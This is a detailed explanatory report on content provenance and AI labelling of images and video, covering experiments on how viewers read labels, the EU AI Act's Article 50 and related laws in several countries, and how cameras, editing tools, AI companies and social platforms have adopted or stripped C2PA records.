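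Attackers can also make a generated picture look genuine. In one example from researchers, the attacker strips the manifest and watermark, takes a screenshot, and signs it with a stolen certificate, adding a statement that a camera captured it. A good checking tool would warn viewers or display no label if it had a record of the theft. Otherwise, viewers would see a label identifying the picture as captured by a camera.

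### An experiment with provenance displays

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) recruited 595 people in the US and UK for an early experiment on how viewers respond to detailed edit histories, reported in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. The team included staff from Adobe and the BBC, which had both helped found the projects behind C2PA.

Participants saw nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed, seven with images and two with videos. On five-point scales, they rated how far they agreed with a claim about each post and how much they trusted the image or video. They rated the same posts again in a feed where an icon opened a panel listing the signers, dates and edits. If someone had combined several pictures, the panel also showed the originals, much as Young and colleagues later recommended.

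After seeing the provenance information, participants mostly trusted deceptive media less and believed its claims less. This effect was clearest for the two composites. Among the other posts, some ratings rose and others fell, and the ratings of some non-deceptive media became less accurate.

Both composites were deceptive, so the experiment didn't test how viewers would react to an honest one, such as a family portrait that combines everyone's best expression. All participants also saw the plain feed first, so some of the change may have come from rating the same posts twice. A comparison group that saw the plain feed both times could have measured this.

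Feng and colleagues marked some records "incomplete", meaning someone had edited the file in a tool without C2PA support, and others "invalid", meaning someone had tampered with the history. They did not explain the terms to participants beforehand, because platforms often introduce new labels without a tutorial. Both markings lowered trust and perceived accuracy compared with normal records, and participants sometimes disbelieved honest media. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of a record with that of the media.

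This confusion could affect the protest video if the program used to denoise it didn't support C2PA. Google Photos can also display an error when a software bug has damaged a record or when the record follows an unsupported version of the standard. In November 2026 the app supported only versions 2.1 and 2.2, although C2PA had published version 2.4 in April. A viewer could easily mistake a compatibility problem for evidence against the footage.

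Varying the icon designs and terms made no significant difference in the experiment. Participants asked for quicker ways to judge credibility, but a label they can read at a glance has little room to show which part of a video someone changed.

### AI labels on images

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple AI labels help people recognise false claims. The 18 participants in five focus groups considered labels useful but were wary of how they would work in practice. The researchers then surveyed 1,354 people in the US and the EU.

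Each participant judged 24 posts with still images. Half the images were AI-generated and half were human-made, and each half illustrated equal numbers of true and false claims. One group saw no labels, and another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. The last group saw wrong labelling on a third of the posts, with the label missing from some AI images and added to some human-made ones.

Participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But participants who saw labels were also more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with human-made images. Labels made no detectable difference for true claims with human-made images.

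Participants seem to have treated the label as a clue to whether the claim was true. To measure how well they could tell true claims from false ones, the researchers used this score:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of true claims that a participant believed, F is the share of false claims they believed, and z converts each share to a position on a normal curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Under the model's assumptions, these scores correspond to picking the true claim from a true-false pair about 63% of the time without labels and 61% with them.

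The difference is tiny and barely reached statistical significance, so it is better evidence that labels failed to help overall than that they did harm. The set of posts was also partly artificial, because the researchers found too few true posts with AI images and rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true.

Half the false claims in the survey had AI images, but only about one in eight of the flagged videos in X's Community Notes data was AI-generated. If people react to videos as they did to the survey's images, accurate AI labels would make viewers more suspicious of the AI-generated videos and slightly less suspicious of most of the other flagged videos.

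### Wording, text and video

The survey used only the label "AI-Generated", so it doesn't show how people would respond to "edited with AI". Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise several earlier studies of label wording and design. Epstein and colleagues found that people correctly associated "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs, all of which led participants to believe that AI had generated or edited the content. Trust in the labels varied with the design, but the labels had no effect on engagement.

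These results suggest that a label can easily show people that AI was involved, but they provide less evidence on whether it can show how much. Altay and Gilardi found that labels reduced trust even in true news headlines, because participants assumed that AI had written the whole text. Photographers complained that the "Made with AI" label likewise made a small edit sound like complete generation.

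Experiments on text have produced mixed results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests this may be partly because many studies use survey volunteers. Its experiment used a probability sample of UK adults and labelled an article as AI-generated for half of them. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but otherwise had limited effects. Li and Yang found no significant effect on accuracy, credibility or willingness to share.

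There is less evidence on video. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which warnings made participants more sceptical of videos, whether or not they were deepfakes, because participants couldn't reliably tell the two apart. According to Feng and colleagues, Sherman and colleagues tested provenance displays for video and recommended concise ones with specific details of sources and edits. They measured how easily people could interpret the displays, but not whether the displays changed people's beliefs about the videos.

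These image and text experiments also do not address videos that are only partly edited. An AI edit may affect only a few seconds of a long recording, but a label below the player applies to all of it. Viewers could doubt an entire interview because of one altered shot, or mistake an unaltered shot for the altered one.

### What viewers infer from a missing label

The extra belief in false claims shown with unlabelled, human-made images fits the implied truth effect. Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with misinformation warnings, where people assumed that posts without a warning had passed a fact-check. On real platforms, a missing AI label is weak evidence that AI was not involved, because the file may have no record and the creator may not have declared using AI. On Meta's platforms, the file may contain an AI signal that the company shows only in the menu.

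If the label "Captured with a camera" became common, viewers might start to distrust videos without it. Young and colleagues worry that this could discredit legitimate footage, such as a bystander's video of human rights abuses.

PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* repeats the outlet's stricter view that, in an ideal system, people should not trust an image without a record. That would remove the advantage of deleting a record. But the rule would work only if nearly every camera signed its pictures and nearly every editing program and platform preserved the records. Until then, it would count against the bystander's phone video of the protest as well as against a forgery.

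Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools might eventually show a message when they cannot establish a file's provenance, instead of showing nothing. The message would be accurate for most files, but the reactions to incomplete records in Feng and colleagues' experiment suggest that many viewers would take it as a reason to doubt the footage.

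## How laws define an edit that needs marking

Platforms write most of their own labelling rules, but some governments now require marks on AI-generated and AI-edited media. The most detailed requirements are in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The article exempts minor edits, so applying it requires deciding which edits are minor.

### Providers and deployers

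Article 50 requires the provider of an AI system, the company that puts it on the market under its own name, to put a machine-readable mark in the system's output and make sure people can find out that AI generated or manipulated it. It also requires a deployer, anyone who uses the system professionally, to tell viewers when the result is a deepfake.

For the newsroom's protest video, the maker of the denoising program is the provider and the newsroom is the deployer. A platform that only hosts the clip is not a provider or deployer, and neither is a bystander who edits a phone video for purely personal reasons.

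The provider does not have to mark output to the extent that the system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not "substantially alter" the user's material "or the semantics thereof". Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt.

The deployer's duty has no exception for editing. It depends on whether the content is a deepfake. Under the Act, a deepfake is a picture, sound recording or video that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles a person, place, object, entity or event that exists, and that someone would wrongly take to be authentic or true.

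Both duties apply only to content made or altered with AI. Article 50 does not cover the slowed Pelosi video, the BBC's splice of Trump's speech or a genuine clip with a false caption if their makers used ordinary software.

### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain which edits the Commission thinks need marking. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

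The Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. An edit goes further if it changes the content in a material way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The Commission uses the same three words to decide whether an alteration is substantial. Its examples include these:

| Type of edit | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
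| Noise and sharpness | Removing noise or sharpening for clarity, without changing the meaning | None listed |
| Light and colour | Minor corrections; turning black and white into colour | Extreme changes that alter the message; changing a person's skin colour |
| Objects and people | Removing dust spots; deleting or obscuring a background | Removing, replacing or inserting objects or people so that the meaning changes |
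| Faces | Removing red-eye; blurring or pixelating a face | Replacing a face or substantially modifying it |
| Framing and time | Minor cropping; minor changes of playback speed | Composites that change how people or events appear |

Denoising the protest video needs no mark if it only removes grain. If the same program turns a dark smudge into a weapon, it has changed the video's meaning and the exception no longer applies. The AI-enhanced frame of the Minneapolis shooting contained invented details, so it should have needed a mark. But the exempt list also includes "pixel filling" for "enhanced clarity", and the image's maker might have described the edit in similar terms.

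Whether removing an object requires marking depends on the object. Erasing a speck of dust is exempt, but erasing a bottle from a protester's hand is not. The exemption for deleting backgrounds is harder to apply, since the background of a protest may contain the police line. In discussing deepfakes, the Commission gives removing a passer-by as an example of a change that may be insignificant. It adds that substantial AI editing of backgrounds in journalistic images, beyond standard editorial practice, may affect how authentic the images seem. The same removal could therefore need no label in a hotel advertisement but require one in a news report.

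Colourising is exempt, although the law firm Covington reported that the Commission's May draft had listed it among the changes that required marking. Colourising software has to estimate the original colours, because many colours produce the same shade of grey. If it gives a flag the wrong colour, viewers may think that a different party organised the march shown in the footage. The general test of meaning might still require marking in such a case, but the colourising example has no condition about meaning.

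Swapping a face requires a mark, but blurring one does not, whatever the blur hides. The rule for beauty filters is less clear, because the Commission says "cosmetic adjustments" may be too minor to create a deepfake but requires a mark for "substantial facial modification".

If one program makes both minor and substantial changes, the exception covers only the minor ones. The provider must therefore tell them apart in each file, but the program usually can't detect what a picture means to its viewers. The provider could sort edits by tool, marking everything from "replace object" and nothing from "reduce noise", but this would miss the invented weapon. Marking every AI edit is legally safer, but it could bring back the problem with Meta's "Made with AI" label if platforms turned every mark into a visible label.

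The deployer has more information, and the Commission expects the deployer to use it. Whether a clip is a deepfake depends on its message, its setting and the expectations of its likely audience, including children and others who may be easier to mislead. A clip can be a deepfake even if the deployer didn't intend to deceive anyone, so the test is closer to whether an edit was material than to whether it was deceptive.

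A deepfake in an evidently satirical or artistic work still needs a disclosure, but one that doesn't spoil the work. A comedy programme that posted an AI-altered speech could put its notice beside the video, while a campaign account that posted the same speech would have to follow the ordinary rules. The ordinary rules also apply to a work that is both informative and creative.

### Best Take and the meaning of "substantial"

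Two years before the guidelines, Meding and Sorge argued in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) that the Act left its main terms too vague. One of their test cases was Best Take, a Google Pixel feature that combines faces from a quick series of group photographs so that everyone is smiling with their eyes open.

The resulting picture shows a moment that never happened. Most viewers would probably still call it authentic, because each smile was real and occurred within about ten seconds of the others. Meding and Sorge answer that a mood can change in ten seconds. One person may have stopped smiling because the others were laughing at a joke at that person's expense, and Best Take would put the smile back. Meding and Sorge conclude that such a picture may well be a deepfake.

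Meding and Sorge then argue that Best Take differs from standard editing because it alters selected parts of a picture according to people's expressions, and because Google markets it as a special feature. Combining several photographs doesn't rule out the exception for standard editing, since the Act doesn't limit editing to a single photograph and photographers have long merged exposures or joined pictures into a panorama. Using AI can't rule it out either, because the exception would then be pointless.

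They reach a different conclusion about Samsung phones that add detail to photographs of the moon. The moon's appearance is not expected to change, so the added texture can make the picture closer to what a person would see. The picture could still mislead if the phone added moon texture to another object, or if viewers assumed that everything else in the frame was equally sharp.

Their other main objection concerns the phrase "substantially alter the input data … or the semantics thereof". If a provider can escape the duty by leaving *either* the data *or* the meaning largely unchanged, a small edit with a large effect needs no mark. To show this, they made two altered versions of a picture. One had a stylised pistol added, while the other had slightly different brightness around a hand. They measured each change with the root mean square difference:

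d = √(Σ(x − y)² ÷ n)

Here x and y are the original and altered colour values, and n is the number of values. Both versions scored 1.83, although only the pistol changed what the picture showed. A concentrated change can get the same score as a diffuse one. Changing every value by 10 gives a score of 10, and so does changing 1% of the values by 100.

Meding and Sorge wanted legislators to delete the words about input data and keep only the test of meaning. The European Commission's guidelines achieve much of this without an amendment, because they treat an alteration as substantial if it significantly changes the data *or* the meaning. The pistol edit therefore needs a mark however few pixels it changes. Read literally, this test could also cover a denoiser that changes every pixel slightly, but the guidelines' examples exempt noise removal that leaves the meaning intact.

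The guidelines also fairly clearly require Google, as the provider of Best Take, to mark the images it produces, because they cover face replacement and composites that change how people or events appear. It is less clear whether a business that publishes the group photograph must mark it, because the business has to judge whether the picture would mislead its audience.

This helps with the drafting problem, but words such as "minor", "extreme" and "substantial" still require a judgement in each case, and a court could reject the Commission's reading of "or". Whether an edit needs a mark also depends on the method, not just the result. A composite of the Princess of Wales's family photographs made by hand in ordinary software would need no mark under Article 50, but a similar one made with Best Take probably would.

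### What the Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, describes how companies can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign agree to follow its mandatory measures.

A provider that signs the Code must normally mark video with both an imperceptible watermark and digitally signed, time-stamped metadata that states whether AI generated or manipulated the content. It needs both because no single method is robust and reliable enough. Fingerprints and logs are optional.

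Providers must also offer a tool that detects their marks. It must be free, except that companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the tool is costly to run. Fact-checkers, researchers and the media always get free access. Where technically feasible, each result must show whether it came from metadata, a watermark or another method. Forgery detection is optional because the Code's drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

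These rules don't require an edit log. The Code only encourages providers to record the type of operation, such as object removal, and recommends combining several operations into one marker to keep the metadata simple. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reads "relevant standards" in this optional measure as including C2PA. A provider could meet the mandatory part with a signed statement that AI manipulated the file. For the protest video, that would be less informative than the denoising program's entry in the C2PA record.

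The Code requires signatories to make their best efforts to keep recognisable metadata on files that users put into their systems, which could help to preserve existing records. A denoising program covered by the Code should therefore keep the camera's manifest, which the unsupported program in the earlier example discarded.

Deployers that sign the Code must put a visible "AI" icon or equivalent label on deepfakes. In a video, it must appear at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. The EU offers versions of the icon with the word "generated" or "modified", and tests in several member states found that the added word made the icon clearer. The Code encourages deployers to use that word and to explain what AI changed, such as a face, but requires neither. Deployers can also use an equivalent label instead of the icon, so labels may continue to differ between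 companies. Young and colleagues want regulators to support a standard visible mark that people around the world would interpret the same way.

According to the Code, the label is meant to inform people about AI's role, not whether the content is trustworthy. The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggests that many viewers will still use it to judge trustworthiness.

By 18 November 2026 the Code had 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Apple and Samsung, whose products many people use to edit photographs and video, were not among them. Companies that do not sign can comply in other ways, but the Commission expects them to explain how, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's.

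### The August and December dates

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026 and applied immediately to systems launched on or after that date. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July, gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows.

The extra time, which has now ended, did not apply to deployers. In October, a broadcaster that made a deepfake with an older AI tool had to label it even if the tool's maker was not yet marking its output. Deepfakes made before 2 August do not need labels, but the Commission encourages people who distribute them to label them.

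Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. National authorities enforce much of Article 50, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible for providers whose AI systems are part of very large online platforms, under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

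### California

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and supply a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure identifies the provider, the system, and the date and time. An October 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start of these duties to 2 August 2026.

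The California law has no list of exempt edits like the Commission's. It requires a hidden disclosure in AI-generated content that a system "created", while the optional visible label covers content "created or altered". A denoised news clip may therefore not need the hidden disclosure, but this is open to dispute because that disclosure must identify the system that "created or altered" the content.

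AB 853 goes further than Article 50 by placing duties on platforms and camera makers. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards and let users inspect it. They must show when the data reliably indicate that a camera captured the content or that generative AI created or "substantially altered" it. Where technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip the data. The amendment doesn't define "substantially", so platforms will have to decide which edits count, much as providers in Europe do, but with less official guidance.

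California's rules cover cameras, phones and recorders first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must embed a disclosure by default and let users choose whether to include it. The disclosure identifies the manufacturer and device and gives the date and time. It could supply the signed starting point that most footage now lacks. Article 50, by contrast, does not require ordinary camera footage to be marked.

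### China, South Korea and India

Since 1 September 2025, China's labelling measures have required providers to put hidden labels in the metadata of AI-generated or synthesised content. Providers must also add visible labels for services that could confuse the public, including face swaps and tools that significantly alter content. Because of the word "significantly", minor edits may not need a visible label, but they have no general exemption from the hidden one. A denoised clip could therefore need only a hidden label, or no label if it doesn't count as synthesised.

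Chinese platforms must check uploads for AI content and label it according to the strength of the evidence. They label content as generated if they find a hidden label, as possibly generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected if they find other signs. The labels indicate how likely it is that AI was involved, but not how much AI changed the content.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must disclose that its output is AI-generated, and must make this clear to users when sound, images or video are hard to distinguish from reality. Artistic works can use a less intrusive notice. The Act has no specific exception for minor edits, so whether denoised video needs a notice depends largely on whether the denoiser counts as generative AI. The government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

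India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, define minor edits most explicitly of the three. They require labels and, where feasible, permanent metadata on realistic synthetic audio and video. They exempt routine or good-faith editing, including colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, if it does not materially alter or misrepresent the original's substance, context or meaning. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and take technical steps to check the answers.

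The Indian definition also covers material altered by computer without AI. It would arguably require a label on the slowed Pelosi video, because the change of speed misrepresented how she spoke. The BBC's splice is a harder case because the broadcaster could call it routine editing. A regulator would then have to decide whether joining two genuine passages had misrepresented the speech.

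## Who has adopted provenance, and what holds others back

The laws on marking media mostly apply to AI companies and large platforms. A signed history of an ordinary news video still depends on voluntary choices by everyone involved, from the camera maker to the maker of the app where people watch it. By late 2026, C2PA products existed for every stage, but a record made in the camera often didn't reach the viewer's app.

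### Cameras and phones

Camera makers added provenance to still photographs before video. Leica and Nikon started adding C2PA support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel. Sony's PXW-Z300, announced in July 2025, was the first camcorder to sign its recordings. PetaPixel's *Sony’s PXW-Z300 Camcorder Is World’s First to Support Content Authenticity* (2025) reported that signing requires a separate licence and works only with MP4 files. That October, Sony extended video signing to four more cameras and said another four would follow, according to PetaPixel's *Sony Is the First Camera Company to Verify Authenticity of Video Content* (2025).

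Bystanders mostly film on phones, and few phones sign video. In May 2026 Google announced that its Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones would soon sign video, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create*. The Pixel 10 already signed photos. Samsung seems to sign only pictures edited with AI.

In September 2026, Apple introduced its own provenance system, Reference Image, as a photo feature of the iPhone 18 Pro (Apple, 2026). Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS and whom Apple briefed before the launch, describes the system in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). He writes that each camera sensor creates its own signing key in the factory, and the key never leaves the sensor. When the user switches to Reference mode, the camera restarts in a strict state, and the sensor signs its raw data before any other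 part of the phone can access them. The phone's security chip signs the accompanying details, such as zoom and exposure. Timestamps set the earliest and latest times the user could have taken the picture.

The signed data stay on the phone. If the user later wants to turn them into a picture, Apple's servers check the signatures, do only the processing needed to make the picture viewable, and sign the result. The user then has an ordinary photo to edit and an unalterable one to compare it with.

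Unlike a C2PA record, this system lets viewers compare the picture before and after an edit, so they don't have to rely on the editing program's description of the change. But a photographer who has blurred a witness's face has to withhold the reference image. Apple's announcement covers only photos, so the system doesn't help with a trimmed video.

Apple Reference Image also gives software makers a second system to support alongside C2PA. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes it as moving trust away from C2PA. The article also reports developers' objections that someone could photograph a screen and that users' anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple checks whether the raw data look like the output of its sensors, and it can revoke every image from a sensor that fails. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether Apple also checks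 for pictures of screens.

### Editing programs

Adobe Premiere can read and write C2PA records, but most specialist news editing programs can't, according to *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (Nobuyoshi Kodera, 小寺信良, 2026), a report on an industry summit in Tokyo that October. Broadcasters also need support in their footage storage systems, video servers and encoders. The steps Kodera lists for broadcasters include requiring C2PA support from suppliers and measuring how many records survive the newsroom's own workflow.

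A newsroom can keep a complete provenance chain if it chooses every tool for that purpose. For a summit in Toronto in April 2026, CBC/Radio-Canada filmed interviews with a Sony camera that signs its footage and edited them in Premiere. The editors added a clip that Adobe's Firefly model had generated and signed, and CBC/Radio-Canada signed the finished video as its publisher. IPTC published the video with its verified chain.

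### AI generators

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has each file before anyone else does, so it can sign everything the model produces. OpenAI has added Content Credentials to images since 2024 and later extended them to videos from its Sora model. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company had passed C2PA's conformance program and would also put Google's SynthID watermark in its images. OpenAI's public checking tool looks for both signals in images. The tool has also checked audio since July, but OpenAI doesn't list video among the accepted formats. If the tool finds neither signal, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed them.

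Google has put SynthID in more than 100 billion images and videos, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). In the same month as OpenAI's announcement, Google began extending checks for SynthID and C2PA records across its search engine, Chrome and the Gemini app. Apple has promised an update by the end of 2026 that will add SynthID to most edited images, depending on the edit.

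Meta joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024. But Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found in March 2026 that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos made on meta.ai. According to IPTC, Meta AI marked images with IPTC's code for the digital source type in an ordinary, unsigned metadata field.

A company may also sign the output of one product but not another. The Sora app marked every video, but the version for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark when *The Washington Post* examined Sora in October 2025. Someone could therefore have used the same model to make an unmarked video.

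### Newsrooms and governments

News organisations have their own reason to sign footage, because a signature helps them defend a genuine recording when, for example, a politician dismisses it as AI-generated. In *Building Trust in the AI Era* (Armstrong, 2025), a specialist at CBC/Radio-Canada cites the "liar's dividend", the advantage that convincing fakes give to people who want to deny real events.

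France Télévisions describes itself as the first broadcaster to use C2PA systematically every day (Rat, 2025, *France Télévisions leads the way with operational adoption of C2PA*). Many other projects have been trials or demonstrations.

In September 2025, the BBC's research department and Sony presented a test of C2PA with video. According to Advanced Television's *BBC R&D, Sony collaborate on C2PA compliant standards* (2025), they produced a film featuring the BBC's AI correspondent, Marc Cieslak, that teaches viewers to check whether a real camera captured a video, who published it and whether anyone has manipulated it. An edit record cannot show the last of these. Sony also presented its new camcorder as part of the effort.

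A year later, Sony and the news agency Reuters demonstrated a faster workflow at a trade show in Amsterdam. The camera sends signed footage in pieces while the reporter is still working, and editors receive each piece with its record attached. If someone later strips the record, Reuters can use a watermark to recover it. Joe Delshadian of Reuters told Sony (2026) that open standards "only work if the information survives the journey from camera to client".

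Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, launched a test version of provenance records for photographs on its website in July 2026 (CEETV, 2026). Readers can click a "cr" mark on a picture to see who published it and what changes were made to it. Suspilne plans to add audio and video later. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two cameras that sign photographs and for subscriptions to services that transfer and process them. The certificate authority SSL.com supplied free certificates.

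On 6 October 2026 the UK government announced a trial, lasting a few weeks, in which its communications service, Government Communications, would attach Content Credentials to some of its digital content. The service said this would let the public, journalists and fact-checkers confirm that the content came from government and had not been "changed in a misleading way". The claim about origin is reasonable, but the claim about misleading changes repeats Nikon's mistaken claim for the Z6 III.

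The government recommends checking files with Adobe's Inspect, but that tool accepted one of the false Nikon images. A citizen would also need a copy of the file with its record intact, which may be hard to get from social media.

### What happened to one AI video on eight platforms

In October 2025, *The Washington Post* generated a video with Sora and confirmed that its record included "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". Reporters then posted the video on eight large social platforms using the default settings. All eight removed the record, and none gave users another way to inspect it, according to the newspaper's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

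Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the expanded description, which people had to click to see. YouTube must have detected something in the file or the picture, so a platform that removes a record doesn't always ignore it. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data, but that some use it internally and show users nothing.

The *Post*'s test used a single clip, and platforms have changed since. It is still good evidence about removal, because all eight platforms gave the same result, but weaker evidence about labels, which can depend on the AI tool and the type of file.

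### Indicator's audits of AI labels

Indicator ran a larger test of labels for its first audit, published in October 2025. Over three weeks, it posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). TikTok labelled only content from its own AI tool.

For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms. IPTC, whose codes many of the files contained, used the results to work out which signals each platform was reading:

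| Platform | AI posts labelled | Signals the platform seemed to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA records, but not IPTC's ordinary metadata field |
| Pinterest | 67% | Both, but not the more complex C2PA records from Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | Enough to label everything from OpenAI, but not IPTC's field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not IPTC's field |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | IPTC's field, but not C2PA records |

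LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. If each company's tools supplied a third of the posts, that would fully explain its score of 67%. Pinterest also scored 67%, but it missed Google's files and recognised those from OpenAI and Meta. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the code in both places until platforms read both.

The upload device also affected whether a post got a label. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google was adding C2PA records more consistently.

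These were easy cases because all the files came from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and Indicator wasn't trying to evade the labels. Platforms would probably label less content from an open-source model that adds no marks. Indicator posted only AI-generated content, so its figures don't measure how often platforms put AI labels on real camera footage. Neither organisation tested whether an edited news video's full history could reach a viewer.

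### Meta, TikTok and X

The results for Instagram are hard to reconcile with Meta's announcements. In 2024 the Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* reported that Meta had used Content Credentials to help label AI images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* also lists C2PA among the signals behind Instagram's automatic labels. In March 2026, IPTC saw no sign that Instagram read C2PA records, and two months later Google announced that Instagram would "soon" support them. Meta may have changed its software in the meantime, or the software may read only some kinds of record.

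TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. C2PA says TikTok had by then labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own declarations. C2PA doesn't break that total down by method or estimate how many AI videos TikTok missed, so the total is consistent with TikTok missing two thirds of the AI posts in Indicator's test.

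X has the weakest public commitment of the three. Twitter belonged to C2PA until Elon Musk bought the company and renamed it. X removed the provenance record from the *Post*'s video, added no label and didn't respond to the newspaper's questions. It may read some signals in files, since Vít found it putting AI labels on ordinary Pixel photos, but those labels left users worse informed than no label would have.

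### Why platforms remove records

No platform explained the removal to the *Post*. Google's spokesperson said that adoption would take time and that Content Credentials were one part of its strategy.

Much of the removal is probably a side effect of recompression. The platform's software writes new files, which lack the manifest unless a programmer has set the software to copy it. Copying it wouldn't be enough, because its hash would no longer match the new file. The platform would have to sign a new manifest for each version, so it would need its own certificates, and viewers would hold it responsible for describing its processing accurately.

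Removing a file's metadata can also protect users, since it may contain the coordinates of somebody's home. The simplest way to avoid publishing them is to delete all the metadata. A platform that kept C2PA records would have to find and redact the location in each one.

Users as well as platforms can remove provenance metadata, even when they have no wish to deceive. Indicator found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop and then posting it elsewhere stripped the metadata that many services rely on, and so did cropping the video.

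### Mislabelled edits, broken chains, cost and demand

Some photographers fear that a provenance record will get their honest edits labelled as AI, as happened in 2024 with Meta's "Made with AI" label. The label gave them a reason to export pictures without the record. Nobody seems to have counted how many did, so the effect on adoption is unknown.

The evidence for breaks in the chain is much stronger. Kodera found support missing in news editing programs and broadcasting equipment, and the *Post* found that records disappeared on every platform it tried. These gaps also weaken the case for fixing any single stage, because a broadcaster that replaces its editing system to preserve records may still lose them when it posts the video.

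Signing costs money too. Sony charges for a licence, and Suspilne relied on a grant and free certificates for a project that started with two cameras. IPTC's guide for broadcasters lists cost among their most common questions. Cost is therefore a plausible obstacle for small or poor newsrooms, but it doesn't explain why large platforms, several of which help run C2PA, have been slow. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement the standard "tomorrow" and lack only the will.

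PetaPixel asked every camera manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 why it was hesitating to adopt provenance. Many were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it. In May 2025, PetaPixel spent two weeks testing a browser extension that displays Content Credentials and found it mostly useless because almost no published photos had them.

That is good evidence of a standoff between manufacturers and publishers, at least at the time. It tells us less about viewers, who can't show much interest in records they never see. C2PA and TikTok publish figures for labels and participating companies, but these don't show how many people open a record or change their minds after reading it.

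### Privacy

A record that helps a newsroom prove where its footage came from can also help someone find the person who filmed it. C2PA lets users leave out or redact personal details, but World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review completed in mid-2025, warns that the products built on it may not respect those choices. A camera app could include the location by default, for example, or a publisher could require contributors to identify themselves.

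A companion specification to C2PA lets a named person or organisation sign for their role in a file. Suspilne uses it to identify itself as the publisher. This is harmless for a national broadcaster, but it could be dangerous for a protester if a platform or government required it for publishing.

C2PA's own study of possible harms warns that use of its tools "may result in human rights violations" and that states might misuse the system. The World Privacy Forum's findings concern the standard's design and don't show that a C2PA record has already exposed a witness.

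Apple takes a different approach and puts the same signature on every reference image, so the signature doesn't identify the photographer or the phone. Gregory praises Apple for separating trust in an image from the identity of the person who took it, and for not relying on location to verify it. However, Apple's servers have to process the image first, so developers questioned how far its promise of anonymity depends on the company.

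### Witnesses without a record

WITNESS has wanted cameras to sign footage since before C2PA existed. About fifteen years ago, people were dismissing real videos from Syria and elsewhere as fakes, so WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group of developers, began building their own capture tools, which became ProofMode. Gregory also worked on C2PA's guiding principles and its study of harms, so he raises his concerns as a supporter.

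One concern is that signing could hurt the people it leaves out. The World Privacy Forum found that software that uses C2PA records to rate trustworthiness can give a file a lower rating for not having one. Viewers may also trust such files less, as participants in Feng and colleagues' experiment did when records were incomplete.

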